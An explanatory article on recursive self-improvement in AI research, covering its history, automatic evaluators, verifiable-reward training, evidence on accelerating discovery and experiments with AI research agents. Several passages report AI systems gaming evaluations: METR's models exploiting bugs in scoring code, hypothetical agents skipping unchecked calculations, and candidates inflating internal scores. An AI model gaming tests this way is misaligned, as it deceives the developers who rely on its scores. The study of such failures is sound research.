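# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: automatic benchmarks, compounding progress and the limits AI companies set

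## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to improve the AI systems that come after them, in repeated rounds. In one round, a model might write a faster version of the program that trains its successor. If the successor is a better programmer, it does the same for the model after it. The idea is about sixty years old and was a thought experiment for most of that time. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now routinely practice a partial form of it.

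### Origins of the idea

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and the better one could do the same again. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later used this passage as the starting point for a study of how fast the process might run. The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it leaves open what happens when a machine is good at some parts of the design work and poor at others, which is the situation in 2026.

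Yudkowsky's early term for an AI that serves as the starting point for recursive improvement was "seed AI", used in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). According to the history in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a seed AI was distinctive because its changes would raise its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. Such growth compounds because each gain makes the next one larger or brings it sooner. In the 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that this process would either flatline or take off, with almost no chance of progress at a human pace.

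The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program with one part that works on problems and another that searches for proofs. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the environment, its own code and a measure of utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making the change now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself. Because it requires a proof, the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove useful, however large. Later systems based on this idea, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, require no proof and keep a change if the modified program does well on a coding test.

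### How companies make a frontier model, and where AI takes part

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Pretraining gives it general knowledge. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and other data, then filter out the poor material with code written partly by existing models. They have the new model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, and a training algorithm uses the errors to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

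Post-training then turns this predictor into a usable assistant. The company trains it on examples of good answers and on tasks with scored attempts, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models also supply some of this training material. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the practice to methods such as Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes and grades the answers, so the answers and the grading change together from round to round.

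Nobody knows the best recipe for either stage in advance, so researchers run experiments, mostly on smaller models, to learn which data, network design or training method to use in the expensive final run. Agents, which are models that use tools step by step until they reach a goal or a stopping point, now do much of the hands-on work. Alongside these experiments, models are also tested for skill and dangerous behaviour, and other models often mark the answers. An early study of such model judges, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that they agreed with people about 80% of the time and favoured longer answers and their own.

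All of this runs on infrastructure, the software that keeps very large numbers of chips working on one job. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them. It has found faster kernels (the small programs that carry out a chip's basic arithmetic), a better way to schedule work in data centres, and simplifications to the circuits of Google's AI chips. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

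Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. That second skill, called research taste, consists of picking questions worth asking, judging which results to trust and dropping an approach that has failed.

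### Loops, evaluators and compute

Anthropic repeats a small test with each new model that illustrates most of the ideas needed to understand recursive self-improvement. Staff give the model a program that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model changes the code, runs and times it, keeps or drops the change, and tries again. This repeated process is called a loop.

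The evaluator is the part of the loop that scores the results. Here it is a clock and a set of correctness checks. The test is also an automatic benchmark, because a computer can run and score all of it without a person's judgement. In other loops, the evaluator may be a proof checker, a test suite or another model. These vary widely in reliability. A sound proof checker never accepts a false proof, but a test suite can miss a bug, and a model acting as judge can make errors that the model under test has learned to exploit.

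Reward hacking is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the speed test, an agent could make the program faster but break it by skipping a calculation that the correctness checks don't cover.

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to answer customers' requests and 25,000 to train its next flagship model. The 15,000 left for trying out ideas are its R&D compute. If AI agents proposed ten times as many experiments, the company would still have the same 15,000 chips to run them on.

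A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same result as a larger amount of training compute. Suppose a better data filter lets a company train a model that matches an older one with half the compute. The filter is a multiplier of 2. Multiplying training compute by all the multipliers found so far gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × …

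If the filter doubles the work a set of chips can do and a new training algorithm multiplies it by 1.5, the two together let the same chips do the work of three times as many. The formula assumes that the gains are independent. A company has to check this, because two improvements can fix the same weakness.

### From routine assistance to full RSI

The examples so far range from a chore to something close to a research programme, and people disagree about how much of that range counts as RSI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the term to cover all of it. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in Eli Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes RSI as "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI companies have for years used models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient and to write data-filtering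 code. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon. He proposes that the law restrict RSI before it reaches that point, by setting a waiting period during which a new frontier model may not help make later models more capable.

Anthropic describes the intermediate stages using its own history. Until 2023, its staff wrote code on laptops, as at any other technology company. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. Agents have not yet reached "closing the loop", the stage at which they build and train models on their own.

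The same essay, however, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for that last stage, so the company and its chief executive do not use the term in quite the same way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the research organisation Forethought uses it as broadly as Amodei does, including for cases where people still do almost all the work. Academic usage is looser still. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that had built and tested an improvement loop, and in 90 of them the researchers called their own loop or system RSI. The search for those studies started from the phrase itself, so the share can't be generalised to AI research as a whole, but it shows that researchers readily apply the label to a single working loop. Amodei's terms avoid most of this confusion by using "RSI" for the whole range and "full RSI" for the far end.

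A feedback loop can also matter when people are part of it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats RSI as a property of an entire AI research operation, including its staff, and focuses on how much of each gain in AI ability carries through the development process to speed up research. By that measure, a company whose staff efficiently check and adopt AI-generated ideas can have a stronger feedback loop than a fully automatic system that produces little of use.

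### What a loop improves, and who checks it

Chen and colleagues sort 1,250 papers, nearly all written since 2024, along two axes. One axis is the thing that improves.

| What the loop improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in use | An agent rewrites its own tools, instructions or code | 393 |
| The model's weights, through training | A model learns from answers it wrote and graded | 340 |
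| The evaluator | Research agents strengthen the rubrics that judge their reports | 318 |
| The research process | AlphaEvolve searches for faster chip code | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is how far the loop is closed, which for Chen and colleagues means who approves a change. If a loop proposes new data filters, for example, an engineer might read each one before it is used. Alternatively, a benchmark might select filters while the engineer audits the results and decides what to deploy, or the system might adopt its own filters with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work uses the middle arrangement, automatic scoring overseen by a person.

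One of the few exceptions is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran all the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to data and recipe, launched the training runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, some candidates set record scores on the system's internal test without improving on the external one, and the system began to count such jumps against a candidate. People still set the objective and the range of changes it could try, so it falls well short of full RSI.

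The axes also separate changes to the evaluation standard from human involvement, which the word "recursive" tends to blur. Chen and colleagues call it bounded self-refinement when a system improves against a fixed, outside evaluator, and open-ended RSI when it also changes the standard by which it counts as better. Full RSI in Amodei's sense depends on whether people take part. A model could in principle build its successor alone and still be measured against a benchmark that people had fixed years before.

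The survey is best treated as a rough picture of the field. A single annotator classified the papers, about one in seven of those added in a second search turned out to be peripheral, and the most advanced loops run inside companies that publish only what they choose to. This selective publication may partly explain why the survey's category for fully closed loops is nearly empty.

### What RSI is easily confused with

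A model that drafts, criticises and revises an answer improves only that answer. Its weights stay the same, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Repeating the process also adds little by itself. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round raised it again. Refinement becomes part of RSI when the better answers are used to improve later models, for instance as training data.

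Learning while in use is closer to RSI. Some systems update their weights for a particular query or session, and others save written procedures to consult later. An assistant that has learned a firm's accounting software is more useful to that firm, but the next model won't have that knowledge unless someone transfers it. Saved procedures also don't always help. On SkillsBench, which tests libraries of them, procedures written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures written by models gave no measurable improvement. Chen and colleagues reasonably count this kind of learning as self-improvement. It counts as RSI when the agent that has learned is working on AI development.

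Rapid progress is the hardest case to distinguish from RSI, because the two can look identical from outside. Anthropic cites a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven, for the length of tasks that models can reliably complete. A feedback loop could produce that trend, but so could buying many more chips. Suppose a new model has twelve times the effective compute of the last one, with a factor of four from extra chips and a factor of three from better methods. The extra chips would have provided the factor of four even if no AI system had worked on the project. RSI accounts for only the part of the factor of three that people would not have found by then without AI help, and the finished model's benchmark scores can't be used to determine how large that part is.

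## Why automatic benchmarks speed a field up, and how much of AI research has them

Many of the people who expect AI research to accelerate reason from mathematics and programming, where models have improved very quickly and where a computer can mark much of the work. Their argument has four premises:

1. Cheap automatic marking allows an AI system many more attempts, and developers can train the system on the marks.
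2. Fields with automatic marking therefore improve faster than fields without it.
3. Much of AI research has automatic marking.
4. Only in AI research do gains improve the tool that makes the next gain.

Solid evidence supports the claim about attempts and training, but the evidence from public records of discovery is mixed on the claim about whole fields. People disagree most about how much of AI research a computer can grade.

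### How marks become training

An evaluator can do two jobs. In a loop it decides which changes to keep, as when a clock and some correctness checks pick out the faster version of a program. Developers can also use its marks to adjust a model's weights, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits RLVR with a number of the past year's improvements, particularly in coding and mathematics. One common version runs as follows:

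1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, say 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The program gives each correct attempt a 1 and each wrong attempt a 0.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average mark for that problem from each attempt's own mark. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.
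5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text of the positive attempts becomes more likely and the text of the negative ones less likely. The updated model writes fresh attempts, and the process repeats.

The developers only need a way to recognise a good solution, so nobody has to write one out for the model to copy. The model learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, because every attempt then gets the average score. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems near the limit of what the model can do. Salvaggio adds that models trained this way write longer answers, which makes them more likely to reach a correct one.

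Reliable marks make this kind of improvement possible, but the training can still go wrong. Scoring only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, so some developers score the intermediate steps as well. Chen and colleagues describe a study of models training on code in which the success rate on first attempts rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the tests were sound.

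### What makes an evaluator good

A good evaluator is fast, cheap, low in noise, hard to game and close to the real aim. Its speed and cost determine how many attempts researchers can make. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about systems of polynomials that had been open since 1939. Others had verified it by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). A counterexample is well suited to quick checking because it is a specific object whose properties a computer can usually work out. By contrast, it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, as Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

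Noise is the part of a score that comes from luck. Testers of the chess program Stockfish reduce it by having every new version play 20,000 games against the same fixed opponent, on the same machine and with the same time limit, so that a few lucky games hardly affect the score.

Gaming is harder to deal with, because an agent trying to raise its score may find a flaw in the test before the people who wrote it do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that new models were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. A test can also miss what people want even when no agent games it. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents had written for a well-known benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

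These failures are the best objection to the first premise, because if a score is easy to raise dishonestly, more attempts produce more dishonest gains. Chen and colleagues cite research on models acting as judges in which training kept raising the judge's score while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. The reply is that better evaluators are harder to cheat. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest, followed by tests and benchmarks, then models acting as judges, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. Across the papers in their survey, loops improved more when their evaluator ranked higher, though Chen and colleagues call this an observed pattern, not a measured law. Unfortunately, the higher-ranked evaluators apply to fewer tasks. A proof checker works only on statements that someone has written in a formal language, while a model can be used to judge anything.

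### What a fast test is worth

Faster tests let a lab find more improvements from equally good ideas. Suppose a lab wants to make a training program faster, and one idea in 50 gives a 1% gain. If each test takes a day, the lab can run 365 a year and should find about 7 of these gains. If each test takes three months, it can run only 4 a year and should expect to wait more than twelve years for a single gain.

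Noise in the test adds false gains. If the test wrongly passes 5% of useless ideas, the fast lab, which tries about 358 of them in a year, accepts about 18 false gains alongside its 7 true ones, so most of what it adopts does nothing. Retesting all 25 winners takes only 25 more days, and only about one false gain passes again. At a lab with the three-month test, each accepted idea is just as likely to be false, but each retest takes another three months.

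Retesting corrects only errors caused by chance. Suppose one idea in 100 is reward hacking that exploits a hole in the correctness checks. The fast lab will encounter nearly four of these a year, and they will pass every retest. To catch them, the lab needs a different evaluator, such as an engineer who reads the code or a second set of checks that the agent has never seen.

### Whether fields with automatic marking improve faster

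METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looks for such an effect in public records of discovery. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered data on security flaws, mathematics and algorithms and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026.

Cybersecurity showed the clearest change. A security flaw is often easy to confirm, because one can run the attack and see whether it works. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. AI systems or AI security firms are credited with a large share of the discoveries in these two projects. They are credited with only 1.3% of Microsoft's, though Microsoft's total also rose steeply. Finding more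 flaws does not necessarily reduce danger by the same proportion. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation can lag discovery by months or years.

METR was cautious about mathematics. Submissions in combinatorics had roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers doesn't measure discoveries, and METR could credit AI with solving only three problems from five well-known lists of open problems. That judgement was soon out of date. In early October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, after giving its model about 4,000 to try. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated the cost of each result at between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as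 much as successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. In early December djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and called this unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November Alpöge, working with unreleased Claude models, had solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

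Mathematics owes some of this to good evaluators, though people still do much of the marking. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the checker will also accept a proof of something slightly different. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of the subject. In June, 30 mathematicians had met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems by hand. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems.

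Progress on algorithms does not clearly support the second premise. METR followed seven long-running efforts to make some computation better or faster, nearly all with an excellent automatic benchmark, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent jump. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The contest closely resembles real AI research, yet METR could attribute only five improvements to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for an image classifier, an AI system from Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusual compared with past improvements in that contest.

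METR offers several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws. Models may suit some kinds of problem better than others. AI companies also have reason to keep improvements in their own algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how far public versions of Claude will help with building frontier models, so the public contests may miss much of what AI can do. The fields also differ in how many targets they offer. Mathematics and software security have thousands, many of which nobody had examined closely, while a speed record is a single target that skilled people have attacked for years. By one estimate, the time to train a model of NanoGPT's standard had already fallen about 700-fold since 2019. Automatic scoring may help much more where many easy discoveries remain than where people have already made them.

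METR's figures do not cover medicine or law, and both lack a fast final test. A computer can score candidate molecules in seconds, but a company learns whether a drug helps patients only from trials that last months or years. In law, software can confirm that a case cited in a brief exists, but the only test of the brief's argument is a single ruling, which often comes much later and depends as much on the facts of the dispute as on the quality of the brief. If the second premise is right, progress in both fields should be slow. That is hard to test, because a field without an easy way to mark results usually also lacks a good count of its discoveries. METR makes a similar point about science in general, noting that single-number measures of progress mostly come from problems that are easy to check.

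Measurements of AI skill, rather than discoveries, also give a mixed picture. In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, computer use, robotics and self-driving. The length of task that models could handle was growing at broadly similar rates, doubling about every seven months, which is evidence against a large advantage for mathematics at that time. The comparison covered only benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about work that nobody can score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, one of them built from mathematics tests. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and which developers train largely with verifiable rewards. This is better evidence that scores are useful for training than that whole fields progress at different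 rates.

Paper counts are less informative. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) compared papers across subjects in June and found that output had grown fastest in AI. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, so the growth may be in writing rather than results.

### How much of AI research a computer can mark

Some AI research tasks are much easier to score than others. The table starts with the easiest. Loss, which appears in several rows, measures how badly a model predicts text.

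| Task | How a computer can mark it | What the mark can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip code | Time the code and compare its output with a trusted version | How much the code matters to the whole training run |
| Training speed | Time how long a small model takes to reach a fixed loss | Whether a large model gains as much |
| Tuning of settings | Compare the loss from each setting | The best setting may change with the model's size |
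| Benchmark scores | Run the test and count correct answers | Whether a higher score means a more useful model |
| Data quality | Train small models on each dataset and compare them | Abilities that the chosen tests do not cover |
| Results at full scale | Run the same tests after training the large model | Little, but each trial may take months and cost a fortune |
| Choice of direction | No agreed method | Whether the question was worth asking |

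Even the results in the top row need careful interpretation. Google's AlphaEvolve made one important piece of chip code 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini model by 1%. The code must originally have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. An agent can therefore score well on one part of a system while barely improving the whole.

Model size is a more serious problem. Researchers test most ideas on small models, and an idea that works on them can fail on a large one. The best settings can shift as a model grows. A trick may make up for a weakness that large models don't have, or cause instability that appears only late in a long run.

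The choice of training data can cause the same problem. Suppose a strict filter keeps the best tenth of a collection of 10 trillion words. A small test model trains on 100 billion words, so it sees only excellent text and never repeats a passage. The final model trains on 10 trillion words, so it has to go through the filtered collection ten times, learning less on each pass. A looser filter that kept half of the text would do worse in the small test but could still produce the better final model.

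Companies can reduce the risk by testing an idea on models of several sizes and checking whether the benefit holds steady as the models grow. This takes time and R&D compute, and it makes the test closer to the three-month version than the one-day version. A full run also usually combines many changes, so if seven ideas passed small tests and the large model disappoints, researchers can't tell from that result alone which of them failed.

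In a reply to Patel, Cindy Wu raised a more basic objection to the third premise, which is that someone has to define a metric before anyone can optimize for it. Wu argues that most of the work of building advanced AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. Developers of pretraining methods use the loss on text that the model did not see in training. Patel also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it can solve, or how soon a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

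Held-out loss is a strength of AI research, and few other sciences have anything like it, but it covers less than Patel's answer suggests. A lab that measured loss on encyclopedia articles would pick the data that best taught a model to predict encyclopedias, and a low loss doesn't show that the finished assistant follows instructions or tells the truth. Some of the other suggestions are too slow for a loop, such as the physics test, which would require training a new model on old books for each trial. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives Wu some support, since 82% of the papers it covers on evaluators date from 2026. Researchers probably wouldn't work so much on evaluators if the ones they had were good enough.

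Patel's claim about data is better supported. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filters and ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expert knowledge of other subjects, and they can compare the results by training small models.

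Choosing a research direction is the hardest task to grade. Chen and colleagues split it into judging a proposed direction and coming up with one. SoundnessBench tests the judging. It reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference and compared AI verdicts with the reviewers' scores for soundness. All twelve frontier models were too optimistic. There is no comparable test for coming up with directions. Even with an accurate evaluator, a loop can keep improving its answer to a question that no longer matters, and its scores will not reveal the problem.

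### From mathematics to AI development

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this gap matters less than it seems. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to settle a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

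The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and argues that its absence matters more in mathematics than in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is only partly a means to that. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. An AI company, by contrast, mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it can use a recipe that works before anyone understands why.

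Patel concedes that AI's successes in mathematics tend to be in easily checked work, such as finding counterexamples, but OpenAI's results suggest he concedes too much. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples and describe most as general proofs. Ord's point still holds, because somebody else had already posed every problem. Mathematicians had spent generations writing down the 4,000 problems that OpenAI set its model.

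The comparison is weakest on whether AI research has an equivalent supply of questions. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. On this view, a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas would make a lot of progress without much research taste.

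Faster tests reduce the need for good judgment about which ideas to try, but they don't remove it. With 20 promising ideas, there are 1,140 ways to combine three of them, and a lab that can run 100 tests a day would get through them all in under two weeks. With 200 ideas, there are about 1.3 million combinations, and the same lab would need 36 years. A person or a model therefore has to pick which 20 to start with. This choice matters more when ideas have to be tested on larger models.

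Salvaggio's objection concerns the skills that tests do not measure. He accepts that verifiable rewards have made models better at coding and mathematics, and that coding is central to AI development. But he does not think it follows that models are also gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves at a growing rate. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because copies of one model, working on tasks that a computer can grade, may converge on the same few ideas. Chen and colleagues describe a similar effect in systems where a model sets its own problems, which drift towards a narrow range that earns reward. Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which agents handled the engineering in open-ended research but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

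Patel answers that a method tuned on narrow tasks can produce general gains. Researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also worked for other kinds of text and for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use those models for many other things. These cases show that such gains are possible, but they are famous because they succeeded, and Patel does not say how many methods helped on one benchmark and nowhere else. Salvaggio's caution is the better guide to what a given rise in scores proves. Patel's argument is stronger as a claim about what a company could achieve with a very large number of cheap trials, even if its agents remained poor at choosing questions.

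### Gains that improve the tool

The fourth premise separates AI research from other fields with good benchmarks. A better way to train models can produce a model that is better at research, whereas a new theorem seldom makes the system that proved it much better at proving things, and repairing a security flaw doesn't improve the program that found it. The word "only" in the premise is too strong, since engineers have long designed new computer chips on machines built from the previous ones. But AI research has a shorter and more direct route from each gain to the next.

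After a year, the lab with the one-day test has found 7 gains of 1%, which make its training program about 7% faster. If the tests don't get any faster, the lab will run 365 trials the next year as well and find another 7 gains, so its progress will continue at the same pace rather than compound. Stockfish is in roughly this position, because a stronger chess program doesn't shorten the 20,000 games needed to test the next version.

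Suppose instead that each test is a training run that uses the improved program. The lab can then run about 390 tests in the second year and should find 7.8 gains instead of 7.3. Earlier gains now speed up the search for later ones, but only slightly. If the lab tries its best ideas first and the success rate falls from one in 50 to one in 54, the advantage disappears. A better model could also help by proposing better ideas. If the success rate rose to one in 40, the lab would find 9 gains a year without running more tests.

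This is why the most serious objections to the fourth premise concern the strength of the feedback. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) also considers self-improvement real but does not expect it to cause a sudden takeoff. Patel could reply that the feedback can change in strength as models take over more of the work, so an estimate made in 2026 may not hold for long.

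## What AI agents achieve in AI research with and without a score to raise

Most experiments that test AI agents as AI researchers give them a score to raise. On these tasks, the best agents now often match or beat skilled people within hours or days. Agents have done much worse in the few experiments that gave them a research question and let them decide what would count as an answer. This difference appears even within a single model. In a public training contest, Claude Opus 4.8 covered about two-fifths of the distance between a standard recipe and the human record. It also spent six days on each of two open research questions, and experts rejected both papers it wrote.

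### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

These figures depend heavily on the starting code. Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 520 seconds to 10, a 52-fold gain. If an engineer had already cut the time to 20 seconds, the same final program would be only a 2-fold gain. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. The figures are more reliable for comparing models with each other, since they all do the same task, than for comparing them with people, because four to eight hours of work doesn't show how far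 a person would get in a week.

### Contests that people have already worked on

A program that many skilled people have already tuned is harder to improve. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) announced records on three benchmarks, two of which are public contests to improve such a program. The company's system proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next change. It pursues many lines of research in parallel. Bits per byte, used in the table, is a form of loss, so lower is better.

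| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated best possible score | 0.699 | 0.754 |

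The speedrun record fell by less than 3%, and the kernel result closed 18% of the remaining gap. The NanoChat result is more impressive because the previous best came from several dozen people working with hundreds of agents. Even from a deliberately poor start, a plain design that scored 1.059, the system reached 0.9344, slightly better than the public effort. Recursive concedes that the underlying models may already have learned many of the winning techniques in training, so the system may have combined known methods rather than discovered new ones. In a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company's chief executive, Richard Socher (2026), distinguishes short optimisation runs like the NanoChat one from research systems that genuinely improve themselves.

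In August 2026, Prime Intellect, another AI company, compared 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The winning changes are mostly to the optimizer, the algorithm that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. In May, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents had run about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, and the better one needed 60 fewer steps than the human baseline of 2,990. The company cut off internet access for the August comparison, partly because it suspected that agents had paid too much attention to other people's published attempts.

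The agents in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then the human record stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps in just under nine days, so the share of the gap it closed was

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 82%.

Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are the models' best results, since Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day. Agents have done far worse in a similar test by the company Intology, recovering in about 2.7 days less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

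Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's comparison found the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they treated evidence. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried combining changes that did harm individually but helped together. Many agents also measured the noise in the contest themselves instead of trusting the estimate in their instructions, which Prime Intellect had set slightly too high.

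No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where small adjustments to known methods may be the quickest way to raise the score.

### Agents that rewrite agents

In those contests, the agent improves a training program but does not change itself. Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, also did not change its own search procedure, although its faster chip code helped to train later Gemini models.

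Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that applies a similar search to its own code, which it can read and modify. The system tests each modified agent on a set of tasks and adds new agents to a growing archive, from which it can build later versions. The language model's weights stay the same, so the changes affect only the software around it, such as the agent's tools and the order in which it tries things.

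Weco AI's AIDE², from July 2026, uses one AI agent to improve another. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of Weco's own report, describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a given task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent, tests the new version on a range of tasks, and keeps it only if it beats the previous best. Over eight days the outer loop made 100 attempts, rejected about nine in ten, and found seven successively better agents. On tasks not used in the search, including weather forecasting, two of these agents outperformed the version that Weco's staff had tuned for two years. Every evaluation had a fixed dollar budget, so the agents could not win by spending more.

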